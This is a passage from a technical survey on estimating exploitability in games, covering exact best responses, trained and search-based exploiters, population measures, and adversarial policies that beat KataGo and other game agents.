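OpenSpiel's own best-response routine ran out of memory on all five games. On a smaller version of Liar's Dice that both programs could handle, OpenSpiel took 527 seconds and exp-a-spiel took 0.45 seconds. Published counts of game size need some care, because *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* lists 52.4 million information sets for Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice, more than three times as many.

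The library saves memory by using the sequence form, which records how likely a player is to take each whole sequence of their own actions. If x and y are the lists of these probabilities for the two players, player 1's expected payoff is

u₁ = xᵀAy

where the matrix A contains the payoffs weighted by the probabilities of chance. This is the sum over endings from the first section in a more compact form, roughly 1,000 times smaller than the game tree. With player 2's policy fixed, the product Ay gives the weighted payoff for each of player 1's sequences. The program then picks the best actions from the leaves up, as in the Kuhn example. Converting the policies and choosing the actions both take time proportional to the number of information sets. Most of the work is in calculating Ay, and the library generates the entries of A as it needs them instead of storing the matrix.

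These games are far smaller than limit hold'em, which Johanson and colleagues had handled 14 years earlier. The public tree works well for poker because players see every bet and hide only a few cards. In Dark Hex the moves are hidden, so an observer learns little and the public tree helps much less. Speed also matters more when researchers want to compare thousands of policies. Evaluating the 7,000 training runs of Rudolph and colleagues at 76 processor-days each would have taken more than 1,400 processor-years.

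Sometimes a proof can replace the best-response calculation. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic policy for the first player in classical 3×3 Dark Hex and computed that its average payoff against an opponent who moves at random is exactly 1, the payoff for a win. A random opponent has some chance of playing every possible sequence of moves, so a policy that always beats a random opponent beats every opponent, and its exploitability is zero.

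Later papers have used the library to test learning algorithms. *NashPG* (2025) uses it for Abrupt Dark Hex and Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, and uses OpenSpiel for Kuhn and Leduc poker. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses it to test a program that learns a model of the game and then trains partly on games simulated by that model. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the program took about a quarter as many real interactions to reach the same exploitability that the learning algorithm reached by the end of training without a model. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that estimating action values with less noise lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% in three games of this size.

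Exact values can also reveal differences too small to measure by playing games. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026) compares equilibrium-finding algorithms from the family that includes CFR+. After 10,000 iterations on Liar's Dice, exploitability was 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ when the players updated their policies in turn and about eight times as high when they updated simultaneously. If each game had a payoff of 1 or −1, reducing the sampling error to 10⁻⁸ would take around 10¹⁶ games. Exploitability with simultaneous updates was about 119 times as high in Kuhn poker and 321 times as high in Leduc poker, so the advantage of updating in turn depends heavily on the game.

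Modest increases in game size still make exact computation infeasible. Holeček and Lisý computed exact values for Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, with five cards per player, but could not do so with 13 cards or for Battleship on a 5×5 board. For the latter two, they trained exploiters, whose winnings give only a lower bound on NashConv. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, measured exploitability in small games but used head-to-head matches in large ones, where the public information at some decisions was consistent with more than 10¹⁸ states.

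## Estimating exploitability with search and learned opponents

In games as large as Go or no-limit hold'em, nobody can compute a best response exactly. Researchers instead build an exploiter, an opponent that they design or train to beat one fixed policy, and measure how much it wins. Suppose the exploiter e₁ plays as player 1 against the fixed policy π₂, and b₁ is an exact best response. No policy can earn more than a best response, so

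u₁(e₁, π₂) ≤ u₁(b₁, π₂)

Timbers and colleagues add up the exploiters' payoffs from both seats and call the sum approximate NashConv. It is a lower bound on the true NashConv and equals it only if the exploiters do as well as exact best responses.

A large win for the exploiter proves that the policy has a weakness, but a small win could mean either that the policy is robust or that the exploiter is poor. An exploiter's exploitation ability is the share of the available gain that it wins. This depends on which moves it is allowed to make and how well it chooses among them through search or training.

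The lower bound holds regardless of how researchers find the exploiter, as long as the exploiter follows the rules and plays against the real policy. Researchers usually estimate the payoffs from a limited number of games, so the bound still has sampling error. In one poker experiment, Timbers and colleagues played 200,000 hands to get the standard error below 30 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). Halving the error would take four times as many hands.

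Sampling error can also push an estimate above the true value. If researchers try several exploiters and report the highest average winnings, they tend to pick an exploiter that was lucky. They can avoid this by choosing the best exploiter on one set of games and measuring its winnings on another.

### Local best response

Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced local best response (LBR) in 2016 to test programs that play no-limit hold'em. LBR looks one action ahead and uses a simple assumption about the rest of the hand. At each decision it does the following:

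1. It works out how likely the opponent is to hold each possible hand. After every action by the opponent, LBR multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the fixed policy takes that action with that hand, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
2. It estimates the value of each action it may take, assuming that both players will check or call from then on. For a bet, it also looks up how often the policy would fold.
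3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

For example, suppose there are 10 chips in the pot and LBR can check or bet 10. If it has a 30% chance of holding the better hand at the end, checking is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 chips. Suppose the policy would fold to a bet 60% of the time, and LBR would beat the hands that call 20% of the time. Betting is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4

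LBR bets to take advantage of an opponent who folds too often. It uses its estimates only to choose actions. The exploitability estimate comes from what LBR wins in complete hands, so a bad assumption makes LBR play worse but doesn't make the policy look more exploitable than it is.

LBR's results depend heavily on which bet sizes researchers let it use. Timbers and colleagues cite an earlier study in which LBR's result against one fixed policy ranged from −867 to 46 mbb/h as the allowed bets changed. In another study, the range was 496 to 3,763 mbb/h. A negative result gives no information about how exploitable the policy is. If the players alternate seats, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average, and a best response does at least as well, so a loss shows only that LBR played badly.

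Restricting LBR's options can increase its winnings, which can never happen with an exact best response. Against the poker program Slumbot, LBR won 763 mbb/h when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round. When it had to check or call in the first two rounds, it won 3,763 mbb/h. With the same restriction and only two bet sizes, it won 4,020 mbb/h. A likely reason is that LBR's check-or-call assumption is least accurate early in a hand, when the most betting is still to come.

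### Tree search with a learned value estimate

It is not obvious what should replace the check-or-call assumption in games other than poker. Timbers and colleagues therefore designed an exploiter called ISMCTS-BR, which learns to estimate the value of a position. The name stands for "information set Monte Carlo tree search best response". Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations and concentrating on the most promising ones. At each decision, ISMCTS-BR does the following:

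1. It calculates the exact probability of each history h in its current information set s:

   Pr(h | s) = p(h) · x₂(h) / Σ p(h′) · x₂(h′)

Here p and x₂ are the probabilities that chance and the fixed policy make the moves leading to a history, and the sum covers every history h′ in s. These are the same weights as in the exact calculation.
2. It draws one history using these probabilities. In poker, this means dealing the opponent a plausible hand.
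3. It plays forward from that history. On the opponent's turns, it follows the fixed policy. On its own turns, it favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations, actions that a neural network recommends and actions it has rarely tried.
4. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, ISMCTS-BR records the payoff. If it reaches a position not yet in the search tree, ISMCTS-BR adds the position and records the network's estimate of its value.
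5. It updates the average result of each action it took. It keeps one average for each action at each information set, so its choices can't depend on the hand it dealt the opponent.
6. After a set number of simulations, it picks a move based on how often it tried each one.

The network learns from complete games against the fixed policy. It learns to predict the final payoff and the actions that the search tried most often. Better predictions improve the search, which then provides better training examples. AlphaZero learns the same way, except that its opponent improves along with it.

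Earlier versions of this kind of search did not use exact probabilities for the hidden information and would not always find a best response, even with unlimited simulations. In the Kuhn poker example from the first section, a search that treats the jack and the king as equally likely after a bet would value calling with the queen at 0 and folding at −1. It would therefore always call, even against a player who never bluffs.

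To calculate these probabilities, ISMCTS-BR needs access to the fixed policy and a list of everything the opponent might be hiding. The list is short in Texas hold'em, but it can be too long to store in games with many hidden pieces. If the policy is slow to run or outputs only its chosen moves, researchers can train a second network to imitate it and use that network in the search. A poor imitation weakens the exploiter, but the exploiter's winnings against the real policy still give a lower bound on exploitability.

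ISMCTS-BR takes a lot of compute to train. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to play games and four TPUv2 chips to train the network. Training took 100,000 steps of 2,048 examples each, or about 205 million examples in total.

### How close ISMCTS-BR gets to the exact value

Timbers and colleagues first tested ISMCTS-BR on policies whose exploitability they could compute or look up. These figures come from the version presented at the IJCAI conference in 2022 and differ from those in the first draft. In limit hold'em, the results in mbb/h were:

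| Fixed policy | ISMCTS-BR | LBR | Exact NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

The table sums both seats, so its figure for always folding is twice the exploitability of 750 that Johanson and colleagues calculated. ISMCTS-BR found 90% of the available gain against random play, and LBR found 65%. LBR did slightly better against the player who always calls, because its assumption about that opponent is correct.

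ISMCTS-BR also found 98% of the exact value against random play in Leduc poker and between 95% and 97% in three sizes of Goofspiel. It did worse against a player who always raises, finding 89% of the exact value in limit hold'em and 77% in a version of no-limit hold'em with restricted bets. The no-limit figure may be too low, because Timbers and colleagues divided by an upper bound on the exact value.

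These opponents ignore the state of the game, so a single counter-strategy always works against them. Timbers and colleagues therefore also tested policies from ten iterations of CFR+, which respond to the state but still make mistakes. ISMCTS-BR found between 94.9% and 99.9% of these policies' NashConv in small versions of Goofspiel and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive.

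With more CFR+ iterations, the policies became less exploitable and the percentages became less informative, since a small absolute error can be a large percentage of a low exploitability. The tests are therefore least informative about strong policies in large games, the ones researchers most need to estimate. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb/h from a reproduction of Slumbot, less than a third of what LBR won from the original under the restrictions most favourable to LBR. Differences between the two versions of Slumbot may account for some of the gap, but a general method like ISMCTS-BR can clearly miss much of what a specialised one like LBR finds.

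### Exploiters trained by reinforcement learning alone

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs less information about the policy being tested than ISMCTS-BR does. Researchers freeze that policy and let a learner play against it repeatedly. The learner sees only what a legal player would see, and it doesn't need the policy's probabilities or have to calculate what hidden information the opponent might have. Researchers often train the learner with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much the learner's policy changes in each update.

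The main difficulty is exploration. In the earlier example, a strong chess program has a single losing line. If the line is ten moves long and the learner has about 30 legal choices at each move, a learner moving at random would find it about once in 6 × 10¹⁴ games. Until then, it never receives the reward that would teach it to play the line. When a learner's winnings level off, researchers therefore can't conclude that the policy has no other weaknesses, because the learner may have found only the easy ones.

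One precaution is to train several exploiters by different methods and take the highest result. Li, Wang and Jin (2026) do this in *Mean-Field Diffuser* for games with up to 10,000 agents, in which each agent's rewards depend on the others only through their overall distribution. They replace one agent with an exploiter while the others keep playing the fixed policy. They train one exploiter with PPO, one with REINFORCE (an older and simpler policy gradient method), and one that learns to estimate the value of each action and picks the highest. Each exploiter trains for 50,000 games, and they then measure its winnings over 1,000 more.

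The PPO and greedy exploiters each found at least 97% of the exploitability that REINFORCE found in two of the games, and at least 94% in Battle, a combat game between two teams. More training barely changed the results. Li and colleagues present the highest of the three results as a tight lower bound on exploitability. But they compare the exploiters only with one another, and all three could miss the same weakness. Agreement is also less surprising in one of the games, the Ising model, because each agent acts only once, so exploiters have no long plans to find. Agreement was lowest in Battle, where a game can last 1,000 steps.

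### Testing against a fixed pool

Playing the policy against a pool of existing opponents and reporting its worst average result takes less computation. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tested this method with 43 programs, mostly from competitions held in the early 2000s. Each game consists of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and a program can use the earlier rounds to predict its opponent's next move. Some of the programs are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock. The strongest predict the opponent's move in several ways and use whichever has worked best so far.

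For each program, Lanctot and colleagues recorded the most that any member of the pool won from it. They then trained eight exploiters against the same program, using two learning algorithms, each with a memory of one, three, five or ten rounds. The best member of the pool won an average of 316.1 points per game, which is 75.2% of the 420.3 won by the best trained exploiter. For most programs, the share was between 50% and 100%. The trained exploiters also give only a lower bound on how much a program can lose, so the pool's share of the true worst case may be smaller.

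A player who picks every move at random should have an exploitability of zero, but the estimate from the pool was 9.31 for one such player. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this partly to taking the maximum of noisy averages. The score in a 1,000-round game against a random player has a standard deviation of about 26 points. If each average covers 50 games, the highest of 43 averages would be about 8 by chance alone.

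The pool results took much less computation than training eight exploiters for every program, so Lanctot and colleagues used them for most of their comparisons. This makes sense for ranking many agents quickly, but it is riskier for agents that trained against the same pool. They may have learned to beat those 43 opponents without becoming any harder for a new opponent to exploit.

### Measuring a whole population

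Some training methods produce a population of policies instead of a single policy. A player can draw a policy from the population at random before each game, using whatever probabilities work best. Two measures of a population's strength differ in which opponents they include.

Relative population performance compares two specific populations, P and Q. The researcher plays every member of P against every member of Q and records the average payoffs to P in a table A. If p and q are the probabilities with which each side draws its policies, the measure is

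v(P, Q) = max over p of [min over q of pᵀAq]

This is the value of a smaller game in which each side may use only its own population. It shows which population has the advantage, but does not measure performance against opponents outside Q.

Population effectivity lets the opponent play any policy at all. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, introduced it to measure the best guarantee that a population can provide. If α gives the probability of drawing each member πₖ, it is

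PE(P) = max over α of [min over π₂ of Σ αₖ · u₁(πₖ, π₂)]

For a single policy in a symmetric zero-sum game, this is minus the amount it loses to a best response, so higher is better.

The two measures can differ in rock-paper-scissors. If both populations contain only the policy of always playing rock, relative population performance is 0, because the two sides always tie. Population effectivity is −1, because an outside opponent can always play paper. If P also contains the policies of always playing paper and always playing scissors, relative population performance rises to 1, because always playing paper beats the other population's rock. P's population effectivity is 0, because drawing the three policies equally often gives the equilibrium strategy.

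Population effectivity also separates the quality of the policies from the quality of the final mixture that training produces. Liu, Jia and colleagues tested several variants of Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which builds a population by repeatedly adding a best response to a mixture of its members. In a game designed to contain many cycles, adding a reward for novel behaviour to one variant raised the exploitability of its final mixture from 0.132 to 0.411. Population effectivity barely changed, from −0.125 to −0.126. The population still contained a good mixture, but training had produced a worse one. Exploitability is the more relevant figure for someone who plans to use the final mixture.

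Calculating population effectivity still requires a search for the worst-case opponent, and a weak search makes the population look better than it is. When Liu, Jia and colleagues tested one population in the same game against opponents from successively longer searches, its score fell from 0.405 to −0.122. They reported neither exploitability nor population effectivity for Google Research Football, a simulated 11-a-side game, because they expected approximate best responses to be inaccurate there. Instead, they compared goal differences against the game's built-in opponents.

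### Calibrating an exploiter on known answers

Researchers can check how much an exploiter misses by testing it in a game small enough for exact calculation. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) does this for auctions in which two bidders compete to buy a company. Neither knows the company's value, but each receives one or more private signals, which are noisy estimates of it. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. To make the game zero-sum, Naboulsi scores each bidder by their own profit minus the other's.

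Naboulsi mixed an approximate equilibrium policy with random bidding in different proportions. The resulting policies ranged from almost unexploitable to very exploitable, and their exact exploitability was known. PPO exploiters then trained against each policy in both seats. The table shows half of their combined gains, averaged over five training runs.

| Signals per bidder | Exact exploitability | Estimate |
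|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.966 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

The estimate of 0.903 is slightly above the exact value because of sampling error. The exploiters found nearly all the available gain against very exploitable policies but missed much of it against good ones. Naboulsi considers the estimates reliable down to about 0.04 with one signal and about 0.10 with three.

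Naboulsi then used the method on an auction with eight signals per bidder and about 6.1 × 10¹⁴ possible histories, too many to calculate exploitability exactly. The estimated exploitability was 0.999 for random bidding and 0.071 for a naive bidder, who bids their best estimate of the company's value and ignores that the winner has often overestimated it. For policies trained with PPO and a related method, the estimate was 0.000. Naboulsi concludes that the trained policies' exploitability is below about 0.04 and well below the naive bidder's.

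The calibration doesn't support such a precise conclusion. With three signals, the exploiters were already unreliable below 0.10, and the threshold could be higher with eight. A policy with an estimate of zero could therefore be as exploitable as the naive bidder if its weakness is harder to find. Naboulsi acknowledges that the eight-signal result relies on extrapolation, and reports as further support that the standard error did not grow with the number of signals in a smaller auction. But the standard error measures the noise in the exploiter's winnings and doesn't show how much a better exploiter would have won.

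The policies used for calibration may also be unusually easy for a learned opponent to exploit. Mixing in random bids creates mistakes in every situation, so an exploiter sees them constantly during training. A trained policy is more likely to have weaknesses in a few rare situations. Two policies can be equally exploitable but not equally easy to learn to beat, as the earlier comparison between CFR+ and always folding in Leduc poker showed. A better test would use policies from the same training method in the largest games where exploitability can still be calculated exactly.

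Each bidder also acts only once per auction, so the exploiter never has to discover a long sequence of moves. Good calibration in these auctions is weak evidence of good calibration in Go or football, where an exploiter may have to prepare an attack many moves in advance. The method does need little compute, as all of Naboulsi's experiments ran on a laptop.

### Why upper bounds are harder

A single successful exploiter establishes a lower bound on exploitability, but an upper bound requires ruling out every possible opponent. Naboulsi leaves the upper bound for the large auction as an open problem and suggests that a local best response (LBR) might help. However, LBR as Timbers and colleagues describe it is one particular opponent, so its winnings give only another lower bound.

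One way to get an upper bound is to give the opponent extra information and compute an exact best response in the easier game that results. Extra information can't reduce what a best response earns, because the opponent is free to ignore it. In the Kuhn poker example from the previous section, an opponent who could see the hidden card would win 1/2 of a chip per hand, which is an upper bound on the true figure of 1/3. The bound is much less useful in no-limit hold'em, where an opponent who could see every card would win enormous amounts even from an equilibrium player. Go has no hidden information to reveal, so this method doesn't make the calculation any easier.

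## Strong agents that trained opponents have beaten

The clearest evidence that a strong agent can still lose heavily to the right opponent comes from Go. Programs that play far better than any human have lost almost every game to opponents that were trained to exploit them and that amateurs can beat. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end.

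### AlphaZero-style agents

Timbers and colleagues tested their search-based exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, on Go agents that they had trained with AlphaZero's method. Each agent ran 800 simulations before every move. The exploiter could use the agent's neural network to predict its replies but did not reproduce the agent's full search, so the predictions were imperfect. The exploiter used about 132 of Google's TPU chips, as in its other tests.

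These are the exploiters that won about 20% and 40% of their games in the comparison described earlier. Timbers and colleagues then trained the exploiter on a curriculum, starting against an agent that ran one simulation per move and increasing this to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. They report that this raised the win rate to around 90%. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) interpret the same results as a 90% win rate against an agent with no search and 65% against one with 800 simulations. On either interpretation, a better training schedule for the exploiter raised the exploitability estimate, although the agents had not become weaker.

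The paper's first draft, from 2020, describes earlier attacks that took about a day on 68 TPU chips. The Go exploiter won by taking advantage of how computers score the game. It got the agent to pass in positions the agent rated as certain wins. Human players would have removed the exploiter's doomed stones and given the agent the win, but the computer rules counted those stones.

In chess, the exploiter beat an agent trained for 50,000 steps but not agents trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never beat the stronger agents by chance and so had no reward to learn from. The chess agent could not beat the engine Stockfish above level 5, so opponents that could beat it almost certainly existed, and the exploiter's failure was poor evidence that the agent was robust.

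### The attacks on KataGo

In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained exploiters, which they called adversarial policies, against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. The robots performed below human level, so it was unclear whether more capable agents would have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, whose training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor.

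The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their exploiter started with random weights and trained against a series of frozen KataGo versions. It first faced progressively later versions, then versions that searched more before each move. KataGo measures its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it evaluates.

The first exploiter trained for only 20 GPU days and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until the outcome was settled, this exploiter lost all of its next 1,000 games.

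They repeated the attack on the modified program, and the new exploiter found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. The exploiter won 97.3% of its games against the unmodified KataGo with 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at this setting. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

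More search helped KataGo, but the exploiter still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Human amateurs beat the same exploiter, so it had not become a stronger Go player than KataGo overall.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions typical of the ring attack. The original exploiter soon stopped beating new versions that used even a little search. But after another 1,155 GPU days of training, the exploiter won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version using 4,096 visits.

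Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences. Against the December 2023 version, they found an attack that did not involve a ring. KataGo repeatedly gave up two stones for no benefit, playing as if it could recapture when a rule against repeating a board position prevented this. The developer added examples of this attack and a newer ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring exploiter, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version with 65,536 visits.

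Their second defence took nine rounds. In each, they trained KataGo to beat the latest exploiter, then trained the exploiter to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo reliably beat the exploiters from earlier rounds if it searched enough, but it still often lost to the last one. It also lost to a separate exploiter that had never played the intermediate versions, though this exploiter was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

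| Target | Attack | Exploiter's share of target's training compute | Target's visits | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Early pass | 0.13% | No search | 99.9% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 14% | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last exploiter | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate exploiter | Under 5% | 512 | 81% |
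| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate exploiter | Under 5% | 4,096 | 4% |

These shares make the attacks look small because the target's compute includes KataGo's original training. In the nine rounds alone, training the exploiters took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Fixing a known weakness therefore takes much less compute than finding the next one, and a defender who wants to fix a weakness before anyone uses it has to do that search too.

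The third defence replaced the convolutional neural network that KataGo and many other Go programs use. Convolutional networks build up their view of the board from small local patterns, so they might misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, for 563 GPU days. A ring exploiter won 78% of its games against this program at 65,536 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the program as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, so this result is slightly weaker evidence about superhuman play than the KataGo results. It still shows that convolutional networks are not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

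Attackers still had the advantage when Tseng and colleagues presented the work at AAAI in 2025, since none of the three defences withstood an exploiter trained specifically to beat it. They suggested three further approaches but tested none of them. One is to find attacks more efficiently, so that a program can train against many more of them. The others are population methods such as PSRO and defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning.

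### SearchBot and its imitation

Sometimes even training an exploiter against the real agent takes too much computation. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, faced this problem with SearchBot, which plays a version of Diplomacy without messages between players. SearchBot starts from a "blueprint" policy that imitates human games. On each turn, it searches for an approximate equilibrium, assuming everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards. It ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website, with an average score of 26.6% per game, where an equal share among seven players is 14.3%.

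SearchBot needs at least a minute per turn, and training an exploiter may take a huge number of games. Gray and colleagues therefore recorded SearchBot playing against itself, trained a fast network to imitate it and attacked the imitation. They also attacked the blueprint. In both cases, the exploiter started training as a copy of its target, had full access to the target's network and played against six copies of it. The exploiters scored at least 42% against the imitation and 54% against the blueprint.

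The 42% is a lower bound on how much a best response could score against the imitation, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound for SearchBot. The imitation may make mistakes that SearchBot doesn't, and the exploiter may have won by targeting them. Gray and colleagues consider SearchBot "almost certainly" less exploitable for this reason. The imitation is weaker overall, which supports their view, but it also may not reproduce some of SearchBot's weaknesses. Its training games came from SearchBot playing itself, so they contain few of the unusual positions an exploiter might steer the game into. Playing the trained exploiter against the real SearchBot would give a lower bound for SearchBot, and would require far fewer games than training a new exploiter.

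The blueprint result also shows that a trained exploiter can fall far short of the best possible exploit. A simple program that looked only one turn ahead and assumed everyone else would follow the blueprint scored 69.3% against six blueprint players. This isn't directly comparable to the trained exploiter's score because the blueprint played less randomly in this test, which probably made it easier to exploit. Against six copies of SearchBot, the same program scored only 11.1%.

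Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. The experts played 35 games against each target, with one expert facing six copies of it in each game. They averaged 22.5% against the blueprint but only 5.7% against SearchBot. Their entire score against SearchBot came from the five games they played as France, in which they averaged 40%. Five games are too few to say whether they had found a weakness in that position. The overall result is good evidence that SearchBot is hard for a person to exploit within a few dozen games, but an exploiter that could train against it over thousands of games might do much better.

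### FightLadder

The Go results raise the question of whether methods other than plain self-play produce policies that are harder to exploit. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods on the video game Street Fighter II. Two train a pair of players directly against each other. The other three, including PSRO, also train against earlier policies. League training, the method behind the StarCraft program AlphaStar, adds agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

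The researchers froze the highest-rated policy from each method and trained a PPO exploiter against it until its results stopped improving. The exploiter needed only to play against the frozen policy and had no access to its network. It won between 88% and 100% of its matches against every method's policies. League training and PSRO used far more training than the direct methods and produced higher Elo ratings, but their policies were not consistently harder to exploit. For players on the left of the screen, league training reached a rating of 1682 and the simplest method reached 1082. With a 600-point gap, the stronger player should normally score 97% against the weaker one, yet the exploiter won 94% of its matches against league training and 96% against the simplest method. For players on the right, the exploiter did slightly better against league training (94%) than against the simplest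 method (91%).

FightLadder is weaker evidence about strong agents than the Go attacks. The game's built-in computer opponents beat most of the trained policies, so none was close to superhuman. People could also beat the policies fairly consistently with a simple combination of blocking and well-timed low kicks. The results do show that a new exploiter can still beat agents trained in a population that includes exploiters, at least with 600 to 700 million steps of training.

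### Whether an expensive exploit matters

Most opponents will never use an exploit that takes thousands of GPU days to find and requires a copy of the target. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge that limited access could make probing an agent unrealistic for an attacker, in which case the agent's normal match results deserve more weight. KataGo's history gives this argument some support. People had used it to practise and analyse games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting either weakness.

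Once an exploit has been found, other people may be able to use it without repeating the training. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, learned the ring attack by studying the exploiter's games. Playing on a public Go server without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the researchers. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several Go programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

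The exploiter itself transferred much less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo, so it kept mispredicting their moves. Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the attack, beat Leela Zero even when it used 100,000 visits per move. An exploiter's low win rate against new opponents can therefore understate how useful the exploit is to someone who can adapt it.

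Not every exploit will transfer this way. The early-pass attack depended on a particular scoring rule and worked only when KataGo searched very little. The practical risk of an exploit depends on whether many agents share the weakness, whether people can understand it, and whether the developer can fix it before others copy the exploit.

### Training effort as a second measure

Like Timbers and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues consider how much training an exploit takes, which they call training-compute robustness. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of their project, describes the new attacks as harder to find than attacks on the undefended KataGo, though the new ones eventually succeeded.

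Judged by the separate exploiter's results, nine rounds of defence did almost nothing for KataGo when it searched briefly but helped considerably when it searched longer. The exploiter took only 500 GPU days to win over 60% of games against the defended version at 256 visits, less than the original ring exploiter had needed to learn to beat the undefended version. But it levelled off after about 1,400 GPU days, when it was still winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, a level of search the original exploiter had quickly learned to beat.

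A single figure for training compute can also be misleading because it depends on where the exploiter starts. Many of the later attacks began from an existing exploiter, which saved much of the work of discovering the ring attack. A better training method might find the same weakness with less compute, so the compute used in a successful attack is only an upper limit on the minimum needed. The exploiter's winnings are a lower limit on the target's possible loss. Both figures can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is. A graph of the exploiter's win rate against its training compute gives a fairer comparison between two agents than either number alone, provided the target's search budget and the exploiter's starting point are also reported.

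## Exploitability when the opponent is a team

In Go, the opponent is one player who can change every part of their policy at once. A team of opponents can look for improvements by changing one member's policy at a time, while the others play as before, or by changing all members' policies together. NashConv can be zero for a policy that loses every game to opponents who change together, as in the earlier three-player coin game.

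### Deviating alone and deviating together

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a team version of rock-paper-scissors. Four players, in two teams of two, each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. A team plays rock if both teammates choose 0, scissors if both choose 1, and paper if they choose differently. (Xu and colleagues' description swaps paper and scissors, but their argument works only with the rules given here.) A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

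Suppose all four players always choose 1, so both teams play scissors and tie. A player who switches to 0 alone changes their team's move to paper, which loses to scissors. Nobody can gain alone, so exploitability is zero. But if both teammates switch to 0, their team plays rock and wins every time.

A team best response is the best joint policy of a whole team against a fixed opposing team. Team exploitability uses team best responses in place of single-player ones. If π_A and π_B are the policies of teams A and B, and b_A and b_B are team best responses to the other side, then in a zero-sum game

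Team exploitability(π) = [u_A(b_A, π_B) + u_B(π_A, b_B)] / 2

Team exploitability divides the sum of the teams' possible gains by the number of teams, not the number of players. When both teams play scissors, each can gain 1 by switching, so team exploitability is 1. Xu and colleagues don't divide the sum, so they would report 2.

A set of policies is a local Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own policy, and a global Nash equilibrium if no team can gain by changing any or all of its members' policies. Every global equilibrium is also a local one, because a team's options include changing just one member's policy. Scissors against scissors is a local equilibrium but not a global one. "Local" here refers to the number of players who change policy, not the size of the change, since even a complete change of one player's policy doesn't help.

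Single-player deviations can also reveal a weakness but understate its size. If all four players choose 0 or 1 by flipping a coin, each team plays paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. If one player switches to always choosing 1, their team plays paper and scissors equally often and gains 1/8. If both teammates switch to 1, the team always plays scissors and gains 1/4.

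### Larger teams

The more players who must move together, the harder a joint deviation is to find by trial and error. Xu and colleagues' simple game, mentioned in the first section, has N players on each team, who again choose 0 or 1. The payoffs are as follows:

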